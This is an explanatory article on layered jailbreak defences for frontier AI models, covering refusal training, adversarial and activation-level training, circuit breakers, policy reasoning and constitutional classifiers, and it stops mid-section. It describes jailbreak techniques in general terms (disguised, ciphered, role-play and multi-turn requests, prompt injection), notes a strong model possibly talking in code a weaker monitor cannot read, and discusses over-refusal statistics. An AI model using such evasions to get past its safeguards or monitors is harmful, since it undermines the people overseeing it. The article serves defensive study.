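# Layered jailbreak defences for frontier AI models: hardening, detection and retraining on synthetic jailbreaks

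## What jailbreak defences are meant to stop

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm. Developers therefore add safeguards to their most capable systems, usually called frontier models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI lists the usual safeguards as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning before it answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system to give help that its safeguards are meant to block.

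A jailbreaker uses the same chat window or programming interface as any customer and does not alter the model. Someone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, hardly needs a jailbreak, because they can train the refusals away and run the model without a filter. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's test attacks for the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported much less progress in protecting models whose weights an attacker can manipulate. Layered defences assume that the model stays on the servers of the developer or a partner.

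A model can refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly. When the testers used three attack strategies, they succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every domain they tried.

### Why a reusable technique matters more than a bad answer

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has given the fullest public account of which jailbreaks it worries about. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a tier of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It applied these protections as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. The accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and attackers with basic technical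 training, such as an undergraduate science degree.

Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists, who said that making such weapons demands considerable knowledge and skill, is prone to failure and often depends on one or more bottleneck steps. The company concluded that a model would contribute mostly by helping with a long process over many interactions. It does not publish the specific scenarios, to avoid encouraging attempts. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders must take much of the threat model on trust.

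With its ASL-3 measures, Anthropic wants to keep universal jailbreaks rare. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies compares it to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information, as opposed to a one-off toxic reply. The measures do not aim to stop someone from extracting a single, commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of a known agent. Anthropic's announcement of the measures says they also aren't aimed at jailbreaks that work only occasionally.

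*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper behind the ASL-3 filters, explains why a jailbreak's universality matters so much for a non-expert. Non-experts cannot check scientific claims, so they need reliable answers. They need help at many different points, so the jailbreak must work on the vast majority of their questions. They also need detailed, specific answers, because general knowledge is not enough to complete a laboratory procedure.

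The paper includes a simple model for techniques that fall short of this. It treats a weapons process as a chain of steps and gives the attacker a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each, a figure taken from the best red-teamer in the paper's trial (red teaming is an authorised attempt to defeat safeguards in order to measure or improve them). If a process has ten steps and every one needs a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. With twenty steps it is below one in 25,000. Sharma and colleagues rightly call the model illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and it ignores attackers who retry a failed step or look the answer up elsewhere. The independence assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, because a technique that works on the first step will probably work on the rest.

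The danger of a jailbreak depends on the quality of the answers it produces as well as its reach. Anthropic argues that a jailbreak which badly degrades the model's abilities is unlikely to help an attacker much. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 paper, measured the effect of two attacks that disguise the request and the reply. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally, 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under the other. The gap between the two attack scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find techniques that degrade the model less.

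Focusing on universal jailbreaks makes most sense where harm takes many steps, because a defence that tolerates narrow jailbreaks relies on attackers needing help with many questions. In cybersecurity, a single answer can be enough. Under the draft severity scale that Anthropic published with the safeguards of its 2026 model Claude Fable 5, a narrow or unreliable technique can still earn a high rating if it yields a critical flaw in widely used software. Even in biology, one answer at a bottleneck step could help an attacker more than a dozen easy ones.

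### How many answers make a jailbreak universal

Researchers generally agree on the idea of a universal jailbreak, but rarely on what share of queries it must work on. Sharma and colleagues define it as a technique that reliably works on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain, but they don't give a number. Cunningham and colleagues restate that definition with "a majority", which is a much weaker requirement.

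Both teams used a stricter standard in their tests. Sharma and colleagues gave their red-teamers ten CBRN questions and asked for a single technique that got the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give. A language model graded the answers against a list of the points that an unrestricted answer would contain. Cunningham and colleagues kept the half-detail rule but reduced the number of questions to eight. They also introduced a lesser category, the "high-risk vulnerability", for an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight.

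FAR.AI's standard for a universal jailbreak requires less breadth but covers far more questions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, defines a jailbreak as universal when its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer, exceeds 75 per cent in at least one of five domains. Each domain has 72 requests, so a technique must succeed on at least 55 of them. An answer counts as harmful only if it complies with the request, stays on the subject and contains at least half of the harmful points on a checklist.

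OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered a reward for a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five of its biological safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions and offered $25,000 for a single prompt that cleared them all, compared with $10,000 for a set of prompts that did so between them. The larger reward for a single prompt shows how much OpenAI cares about whether a jailbreak can be reused.

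A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose testers try four techniques on the same eight questions and count a success whenever an answer is at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Invented technique | Questions answered | More than half | More than five of eight | More than three quarters | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (62.5%) | passes | fails | fails | fails |
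| B | 6 (75%) | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| C | 7 (87.5%) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| D | 8 (100%) | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Technique C counts as a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's percentage but not by Anthropic's test. If C's seven answers contained 90 per cent of the detail in the unguarded model's answers, and D's eight contained 55 per cent, C would yield more information in total, even though only D passes the strictest bar in the table. If the tester required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, D would score zero.

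In the trial that Sharma and colleagues ran, none of the 113 jailbreak reports answered all ten questions at half detail, so they could say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But nine reports answered more than six questions at that level, and all nine would have counted as universal jailbreaks if the rule had required only a majority. At full detail, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues reply that many of the high-scoring answers were long and padded, or responded to questions reworded until they were nearly harmless, and so exploited the grader more than they got past the safeguards. Their explanation seems to deserve some weight, but it rests on their own reading of the answers.

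Grading errors can also change whether a technique counts as universal. When Timm and colleagues checked their automatic graders against human labels, the graders had counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold. FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

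### From a request to a retrained classifier

Anthropic's ASL-3 report divides the defence into three parts: making universal jailbreaks much harder to find, identifying those that people do find, and using what is learned to improve the safeguards. To make them harder to find, Anthropic added guard classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts or responses and can block them in real time. These supplemented the refusal training already in place under the previous tier, ASL-2. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

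In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's own training is the first defence against a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak. If the training works, the model declines and little more happens. Otherwise, the model begins to write an answer.

As the model writes its answer, a small classifier called an activation probe scores every exchange from the model's internal activity, which adds almost no computation. If the score passes a set level, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to cut the answer off. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent, or roughly 50 refusals per 100,000 exchanges.

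According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic stressed in June 2026 that its classifiers are separate from the model, so an attacker who gets past the model's refusals has not disabled the classifiers. This separation is the reason for layering defences, although it does not show how often one technique defeats both the refusals and the classifiers.

If the classifiers miss the attack too, the user gets the answer. Offline monitoring then examines the stored conversation, as far as privacy and data-retention rules allow. It doesn't have to run in real time, so it can use slower and more accurate methods, but by then the user has already read the answer. That is too late if the attacker needed only a single dangerous fact, but if the threat model is someone who must return for weeks with the same technique, detection after the third conversation may still stop the project.

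Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak through monitoring, a paid bug report, or watching public forums and black markets, it can use a language model to generate many similar attacks and retrain a classifier on them. The company aims to do this within days to weeks, depending on how serious the threat seems. The retrained classifier should then be better at detecting the technique when someone next uses it.

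### What the measures count

Each stage of that route has a threshold, the classifier score above which the system blocks the exchange or passes it to a closer check. A lower blocking threshold stops more attacks but also causes more false refusals, where the system blocks legitimate requests.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of false refusal can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. If 100 of a million requests were harmful, a classifier that caught 95 of them and wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of the rest would turn away about 1,000 legitimate requests, more than ten for every harmful one it stopped. The 0.05 per cent figure in the Anthropic trial does not directly measure false refusals, because it counts everything the system flagged, rightly or wrongly.

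Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies, that an attack success rate depends on the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge, so it can't be attributed to an attack or a defence alone. A low rate may only mean that the disguised request confused the model too much for it to carry the request out.

Sharma and colleagues tested a random sample of their red-teamers' prompts on Claude models. About 14 per cent succeeded against a model with ordinary refusal training and no classifiers, compared with only about 16 per cent against a version with no safety training at all. The latter rate was probably low because the red-teamers had altered the meaning of many questions. The researchers also tested a different set of prompts, after removing every prompt that failed against a model without safety training. On this filtered set, 86 per cent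 succeeded against a Claude model with refusal training. Adding classifiers reduced the success rate to 0.5 per cent on the red-teamers' prompts and below 5 per cent on the filtered set.

One way to compare defences more fairly is to hold false refusals fixed. In their tests of individual classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared how many attacks got through. Even at a fixed average rate, false refusals can affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers barely raised refusals in general traffic but raised them more noticeably for people asking about chemistry.

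## Training the model itself to refuse

The model's own training is the first safeguard against harmful requests. Training-time hardening changes the weights so that the model declines these requests or answers them harmlessly, even when they are disguised. The methods differ mainly in their training signal, meaning what training rewards or penalises and on which inputs.

### Refusal training

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, then adjust the weights to make each paired answer more likely. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is often another model, trained on human judgements or given written rules. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting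 too far from the starting model, which limits the damage to the model's other abilities.

The harmless examples are essential because a model trained only on refusals could score perfectly by refusing everything. Hong and colleagues describe safety fine-tuning as a balance between robustness and over-refusal.

Refusal training works very well on plain harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives harmless response rates of 97.27 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76 per cent for Opus 4.1. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* gives 99.78 per cent for Opus 4.5 and calls the test saturated. If the tests were comparable, unsafe answers fell from about 27 in a thousand for Opus 4 to about two in a thousand for Opus 4.5. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1 to 0.23 per cent for Opus 4.5.

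Later models have not always kept up this progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It handled such requests better on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes each conversation.

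Refusal training fails because it teaches the model how to respond to requests like those in its training data. A jailbreak changes a request's wording or setting until it no longer resembles those examples, but the model's weights still contain the knowledge needed to answer it. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request in FAR.AI's tests, but nearly every attack succeeded.

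Refusals are easy to train out of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, which is further evidence that refusal training leaves the harmful knowledge in the model. A more thorough remedy is to remove certain harmful sources from the training data so that the model never learns the material. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites early evidence for this approach, but the institute considers it unclear how precisely developers can do this without losing useful knowledge.

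### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the disguised requests into the training data. The idea comes from image recognition, where Madry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). A version for jailbreaks looks like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim H}\Big[\max_{a\in A} L(\theta;\, a(x),\, r)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim B}\big[L(\theta;\, x,\, y)\big]$$

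Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $x$ is a harmful request drawn from a collection $H$. An attack $a$, chosen from a set of possible disguises $A$, turns the request into $a(x)$. The loss $L$ is high when the model is unlikely to give the desired safe response $r$. The inner maximum is the loss under the disguise that works best against the current weights. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to keep this worst-case loss low on average across the requests ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average). The last term covers harmless requests $B$ with their helpful answers $y$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts.

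In practice, an attacker searches for disguised requests that get past the current model, the developer trains the model to respond safely to them, and the attacker starts again on the updated model.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for text. There are far too many possible prompts to check, and because words are discrete, an attacker cannot improve a prompt in tiny steps, as they could with the pixels of an image. Developers settle for the best attacks an automated attacker finds. This is the method's main weakness, since a model can become very good at resisting one attacker's style of attack and remain vulnerable to others.

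OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company used large-scale adversarial training to harden Astra, its most capable widely released model, against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent, carried out the prompt injection attacks used in training. On OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

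The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its public competitions against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. It estimated an 8.5 per cent chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5 per cent estimate is higher than OpenAI's figure partly because it counts 15 attempts together instead of averaging over single ones. But Gray Swan's attacks also came from people outside OpenAI, so they are a better test of whether the training generalises.

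### Training on internal activations

Latent adversarial training avoids the problem of searching through text by attacking the model's activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer as it processes a prompt. Split the network at some layer, and call the part before it $h_\theta$ and the part after it $g_\theta$. The harmful-request term of the objective becomes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim H}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\, r\big)\Big]$$

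The attacker leaves the request $x$ unchanged and adds a perturbation $\delta$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, to the activations to push the model towards a harmful answer. The developer then trains the model to give the safe response $r$ despite the perturbation. Because activations are continuous, the attacker can follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and find a strong perturbation in only a few steps.

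*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri et al., 2024) found that latent adversarial training improved resistance to jailbreaks more than a strong text-based method did, with orders of magnitude less computation. The drawback is that the perturbations only approximate the effects of prompts. Some produce internal states that no prompt could cause, so the developer trains the model partly against impossible attacks. A real jailbreak may also move the activations further than the limit $\varepsilon$, or change them at a layer that the developer did not perturb.

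Circuit breakers also work on activations, but they do not train the model towards a refusal. They try to make it unable to continue once it has begun to represent harmful content. Zou and colleagues introduced them in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), with a loss in two parts:

$$L = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(x_s),\, h_\theta(x_s))\big) \;+\; c_r\,\big\|h_0(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\big\|_2$$

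The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with activations $h_0$, and trains a second copy, with activations $h_\theta$. In the first part of the loss, both copies process harmful text $x_s$. The cosine measures how closely their activations point in the same direction, from 1 for identical directions through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for opposite ones. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so training pushes the new model's activations away from the old ones only until the two are unrelated. The second part uses harmless text $x_r$ and penalises any distance between the two sets of activations, so that ordinary behaviour stays the same. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ change during training to move the emphasis from the first part to the second.

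When a jailbreak gets a model trained this way to begin a harmful answer, the text tends to turn into nonsense. In principle this works however the request is disguised, because the method acts on the content the model is producing rather than the wording of the prompt. Zou and colleagues reported that it cut attack success by about 90% in two small open-weight models, with little loss of ability.

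Both methods did much worse when testers designed attacks for them. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li and colleagues tested both against human red-teamers working over several turns of conversation. The red-teamers succeeded on more than 70 per cent of harmful requests against defences with reported single-digit attack success rates under automated, single-turn attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences of various types, including circuit breakers, with methods tuned to each, and exceeded 90 per cent success against most of them.

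The training may still have helped, since the attackers in these studies were skilled and had many attempts. But a low attack success rate in a method's original paper mostly shows that the method stops the attacks its inventors tried. The likely weak point of circuit breakers is the set of harmful examples $x_s$. If an attack leads the model to represent harmful content in a way those examples did not cover, the loss has not moved that representation.

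### Reasoning over a policy and grading the output

Ordinary refusal training leaves the model to infer the rules from thousands of examples. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, made it possible to teach the model the text of the rules and train it to apply them, as Guan and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024).

The method in "Deliberative Alignment" starts by giving a model a request together with the relevant safety policy and having it reason about the policy before answering. A judge model, which also has the policy, keeps only the good results. The model is then fine-tuned on the requests, reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from the prompt so that the model has to learn to recall it. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the judge scores the answers with access to the policy. The judge does not see the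 chain of thought at this stage, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach a model to write misleading reasoning.

Guan and colleagues reported both better resistance to jailbreaks and fewer false refusals. That combination is unusual, but it makes sense if the model is really applying a rule, because it can then recognise an encoded request for a weapon without mistaking a chemistry student's question for one.

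This kind of reasoning still depends on the facts in the conversation, most of which the attacker supplies, so a model may apply its policy perfectly to a false story about who is asking and why. Anthropic reports a related weakness in Mythos 5.1, which accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. The UK AI Security Institute credits deliberative alignment, among other additions, for the progress of the best-defended systems, but it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

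OpenAI's next change was to the thing being graded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan and colleagues pointed out that refusal training asks the model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should not. This works badly for dual-use subjects such as virology, where the same question may come from a student or an attacker, and where a general answer may be harmless although a detailed one is not. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In simplified form, the reward is a product:

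$$R = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

Suppose a user asks a borderline question about a pathogen. With illustrative scores, a bare refusal might get 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without laboratory details might get 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. A full protocol might get 0 and 1, for a reward of 0. Training therefore favours the most helpful answer that stays safe. Yuan and colleagues used the method for GPT-5 and found that it made the model more helpful and its remaining failures less severe.

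The grader's weakness is that it scores one answer at a time. OpenAI notes in its account of cyber threats that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. Refusal training has the same problem, but a model that answers more borderline questions in general terms gives such a user more pieces to combine.

Safe completion is also now a test metric, but the name is slightly confusing. OpenAI's safe completion rate measures only whether responses comply with safety policy, so a model that refuses everything would score 100 per cent. The rate needs to be read together with a measure of over-refusal.

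### How the newest models score without classifiers

For the Astra system card, OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production classifiers, so the results measure the model's own refusals. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote a fixed set of prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The table gives the percentage of attacks on which each model refused to give unsafe help. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September 2026.

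| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 73.8 | 85.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 77.0 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 98.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 91.5 |

The rise from 5.8 to 97.3 per cent exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI says the older models were bound to do badly because the test prompts were built to beat them. Astra, by contrast, had an advantage because some of the attackers that wrote the test prompts had also generated its training data.

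To check for this, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each category from an attacker that it had held out of training. The published scores combine the two halves, but we can still work out a minimum score for the held-out half. Astra failed on 2.7 per cent of the high-risk biology prompts, so even if every failure was in the held-out half, it resisted 94.6 per cent of the prompts there. For cyber, the same calculation gives at least 83 per cent. The training seems to have carried over to the held-out attacker, although that attacker was also targeting older models rather than Astra.

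OpenAI's multi-turn test is closer to what a determined person would do, because the attackers read the model's answers and change their approach. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training.

A refusal rate of 97 per cent offers less protection than it appears to against someone who can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 2.7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 24 per cent over ten attempts and about 75 per cent over fifty. Real attempts aren't independent, however, and one harmful answer is far from a universal jailbreak.

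OpenAI also tested biology refusals on a less adversarial mixture of synthetic, red-teaming and real user prompts, again on the model alone. In the severe category, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 out of 1 for safety and Astra scored 0.998. But GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only about a tenth of the severe biology jailbreaks in the table, so a developer that published only the 0.943 score would give a very misleading impression of the model's security.

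Astra's gain in safety came with more refusals of harmless biology prompts, on which its score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.989 to 0.978. OpenAI fairly calls this a slight regression, but false refusals on this set doubled, from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. OpenAI also cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's high jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, including on legitimate requests.

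### How the same models score behind their safeguards

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards in place, and OpenAI published the results. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent.

A model behind classifiers refused 83 per cent of harmful requests, while the bare model scored above 97 per cent on jailbreaks. The gap probably arose because SecureBio drew the line between harmful and harmless in a different place from OpenAI's policy. The tests also used different prompts, so the difference between the scores does not measure what the classifiers contribute. Sharma and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, is still the cleanest because they ran the same filtered prompts with and without classifiers.

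OpenAI tested Astra and its safeguards together against jailbreaks aimed at cyber misuse. Jailbreaks known from earlier models did not produce a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI then added mitigations. The searches had access to the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which made finding jailbreaks easier than it would be for an outsider.

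Anthropic's latest two models also show why it helps to keep the two kinds of score apart, since a model can get a little worse at refusing while the system around it stays hard to break. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. The slightly weaker single-turn results mentioned above come from Anthropic's standard harmful-request tests of Mythos 5.1. For Fable 5.1, with its safeguards in place, the company says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

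### Are more capable models harder to jailbreak?

Models do not become resistant to jailbreaks just by becoming more intelligent. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough that nobody could talk them into harmful answers.

His team at the UK AI Security Institute tested the idea with data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. The team compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with the average success rate of a selection of the competition's attacks against it. Differences in GPQA score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). That is a correlation of about 0.31, which Davies says was positive, so more capable models tended to be slightly more robust.

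This is good evidence against the simple claim, but it has limits. GPQA is only one measure of capability, and Davies calls it flawed. The attacks targeted agents across a range of harms, so the results may not predict how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak for biology. R² measures how widely the models scatter around the trend, not how steep it is, although Davies adds that the changes in robustness were not dramatic either. Developers also put very different amounts of work into defending their models, which could hide a real effect of capability as easily as create a false one.

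OpenAI's newer results help with that last problem, because they compare models from one developer. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks, against 51.8 for GPT-5.5. On the jailbreak prompts in the table, it did worse than GPT-5.5 on high-risk biology, better on severe violence and about the same elsewhere. GPT-6 Luna scores 60.8 on HealthBench Professional, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it resisted 73.8 per cent of the high-risk biology attacks, compared with 5.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of prompts favours Luna, and refusing too much may also raise its figure, but such a large gap between models of similar ability on that test suggests that training made the difference. Consistent with this, Anthropic calls the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 its most capable, yet that model became slightly worse at refusing single harmful requests.

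There is some evidence that more capable models are more robust. OpenAI says it gave the three GPT-6 models the same types of data and training, and Astra, the most capable, had the highest score in every category. GPT-6 Sol beat the smaller Luna in every category but cyber. Perhaps a more capable model learns more from the same robustness training. Three models are too few to establish this, but it would be compatible with the institute's weak correlation, since most models in its sample would have had little of that training.

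A more capable model can also be harder to defend. The institute notes that an attacker and a strong model may be able to converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot read. The institute and Davies both conclude that robustness has come mostly from effort and investment, and OpenAI's results do little to contradict this.

### Cheap to run and slow to repair

Trained refusals reliably stop plain harmful requests and many mildly disguised ones. They need no second model to read the conversation, so they add no computation to a query, except that a reasoning model uses some of its chain of thought to consider the policy. They also apply to every subject, whereas developers often build classifiers for only a few domains, as Anthropic did at the launch of ASL-3. In other domains, the model's own training may provide most of the protection. But this coverage has gaps, and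 the UK AI Security Institute has seen models answer some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Repairing this layer takes longer than repairing a classifier. The weights that produce refusals also produce the model's code, medical advice and everything else, so training against one jailbreak can change unrelated behaviour. This can happen even in a careful training run, as the rise in Astra's false refusals on biology shows. A developer therefore has to repeat much of its testing before it releases new weights, whereas after retraining a separate classifier it can check little more than what the classifier now blocks.

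OpenAI's recent releases fit this pattern. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company improved the classifiers and other system-level safeguards for GPT-5.6, then invested further in the model's own refusals for Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had better classifiers, but the model was still easy to jailbreak without them. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, even a slow repair is impossible because the developer cannot change their copies.

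Developers can make some changes faster than retraining allows, such as editing a system prompt like the one on claude.ai, which takes minutes. OpenAI also trained Astra with stricter refusal boundaries that it can switch on without retraining. Under the stricter biology boundary, Astra scored 0.977 for safe completion on a wider set of dual-use prompts. For cyber, OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk. This spares most users the extra refusals, but something other than the model has to flag the account first, so an attacker with a new jailbreak and a clean record still faces the standard model.

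## Guard classifiers trained on synthetic conversations

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to harden the model by fine-tuning it on successful attacks. The training did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code, which is partly why they turned to separate classifiers.

A guard classifier needs many examples of what to block, and real conversations about making chemical weapons are scarce. Experts could write some by hand, but they would have to start again for each new subject. Sharma and colleagues instead wrote down the rules and had a language model produce the examples. They called the resulting safeguards Constitutional Classifiers.

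### Writing the constitution

The constitution is a list of rules in plain English, with one part for prohibited content and another for permitted content. For example, Anthropic says the classifiers should allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas.

The published constitution for chemical weapons prohibits help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any Schedule 1 chemical, the category that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. It also prohibits help with evading the checks on people who order controlled chemicals. The permitted part is much longer and covers harmless chemistry, such as fermentation and school laboratory work, and harmless subjects outside chemistry, such as gardening. It also covers harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons and the model's own training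 is meant to handle other harmful requests. Some permitted entries use wording similar to the prohibited ones but describe harmless activities, such as purifying natural gas or getting access to a college laboratory.

Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without the examples generated from the permitted part, and found that including them improved robustness by more than 40 per cent. These examples of content to let through help stop attacks because a classifier that confuses fermentation with weapons production needs a high blocking threshold to keep false refusals within the developer's limit, and a high threshold lets more attacks past.

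### From a rule to a labelled conversation

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* gives an example of the boundary between allowed and disallowed requests: Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals. Both kinds of request go through the same pipeline.

A "helpful-only" model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse, writes prompts for every entry in the constitution. It might write a student's question about why an experiment produced less than the textbook predicts for a permitted entry on basic chemistry, and it writes requests for a synthesis for the prohibited entry on production. It then answers the prompts, and another prompted model removes any accidental refusals, because a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to block refusals.

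The developer now has a homework conversation labelled harmless and a synthesis conversation labelled harmful. Both use clear, direct language, which attackers tend to avoid. The developer therefore augments the conversations, using software and language models to translate or rephrase the text, wrap it in known jailbreak disguises, change the system prompt, and combine several of these changes. Each conversation keeps its original label. In the prototype, Sharma and colleagues augmented harmless examples as well as harmful ones. If the homework question also appears in French or inside a role-play, the classifier is less likely to treat French or role-play as a sign of danger.

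Ciphers are an exception, because the classifier is instructed to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or private language, whatever the hidden message contains. A student who wrote her homework question in her own code would not get an answer. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, since few students do this and attackers often do.

For the prototype, the researchers also gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak types and had it write new attacks, some spread over several turns. They left this material out of the training data for the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples produced this way were too close to the prohibited categories and made the labels noisy. They warn that poor-quality attacks can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model. Developers can use similar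 methods on attacks observed in real use.

The last component is a pool of ordinary, harmless conversations, which Anthropic collected from outside contractors rather than from its customers. Like the permitted part of the constitution, these conversations reduce false refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that more training data, more kinds of augmentation and larger classifiers generally improved detection at a fixed rate of false refusals.

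### Scoring a reply as it streams

The researchers then fine-tuned two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the user's prompt inside a template that explains the task, then completes a sentence saying whether the dialogue is harmful. It performed best when fine-tuned from a base model, which had been trained only to predict text. Starting from a model with safety training gave worse results, probably because that model already applied a broader definition of harm.

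The output classifier has to work while the user is reading. After each token, a word or fragment of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the reply. In slightly simplified notation, the training loss is:

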